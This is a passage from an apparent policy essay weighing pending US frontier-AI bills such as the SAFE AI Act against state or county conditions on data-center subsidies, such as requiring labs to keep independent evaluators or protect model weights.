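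But these proposals are not yet law. Representative Sara Jacobs's office announced an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19 (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The act is still a discussion draft, with one Republican backer, Celeste Maloy. The original FRONTIER Act was introduced in July with sponsors from both parties, but Jay Obernolte, the Republican who co-led it, has not formally joined the new version. Saxena reported in September, in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor.

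Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in January 2027, most of its rules would not take effect until July 2028, 18 months later. However, the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately.

The government would also need enough skilled staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a similar requirement would bind only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity". The paper adds that, with only about five frontier labs, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

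### Whether to use site conditions anyway

Some politicians already want to use data centers to influence AI development. Klaus and MacCarthy report that in March 2026 Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to stop data center construction, explicitly to pause "the development of AI". Klaus and MacCarthy also want enforceable terms for data centers, but their aim is to protect electricity customers. Heim and colleagues' proposal for compute providers relied on legal duties rather than subsidies.

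The best argument for state action is that a state can act before Congress does and make a temporary practice last. It could offer Alder the $100 million only if Cedar kept independent evaluators for as long as it used the building. Cedar might already be paying for evaluators, so the promise would add little expense, and Alder could compensate Cedar through lower rent. If Cedar later dismissed the evaluators, the state could reclaim money from Alder, which could recover it from Cedar if their lease allowed it. OpenAI's current pilots carry no comparable penalty.

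Local officials may also have political reasons to ask. In a Gallup poll that Klaus and MacCarthy cite, seven in ten Americans opposed data center construction. Of those opponents, 14 percent gave negative views of AI as a reason and 15 percent mentioned energy costs. A county that negotiates only about electricity and jobs does not address the concerns about AI.

The case for concentrating on direct law starts from the $500 million condition. Giving a government the power to stop a dangerous release could cost a lab more than most subsidies are worth, and a landlord can always decline a subsidy, but a lab can't decline a law. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), by Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, argues for federal rules on frontier developers. Bullock called the Great American AI Act, the draft from which the FRONTIER Act came, the best federal framework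 yet proposed, but thought its sweeping preemption of state AI laws would make it harmful overall. Hashim considers the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the current proposals and its 18-month delay its biggest problem.

Site conditions could also hinder better policy. A state that relies on a tax break to influence labs has to keep giving up the revenue. Companies could cite a weak promise in a county agreement as proof that someone was already regulating their models. Legislators would also spend time on contracts that cover some of a lab's sites instead of working on a law that covers the lab.

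Those objections are convincing against any rule about when a lab may release a model. They are weaker against cheap duties, such as protecting model weights in the building or continuing to admit evaluators, that a state can add to a subsidy it would grant anyway. The state could avoid competing with a federal law by letting its condition expire once federal rules required the same thing.
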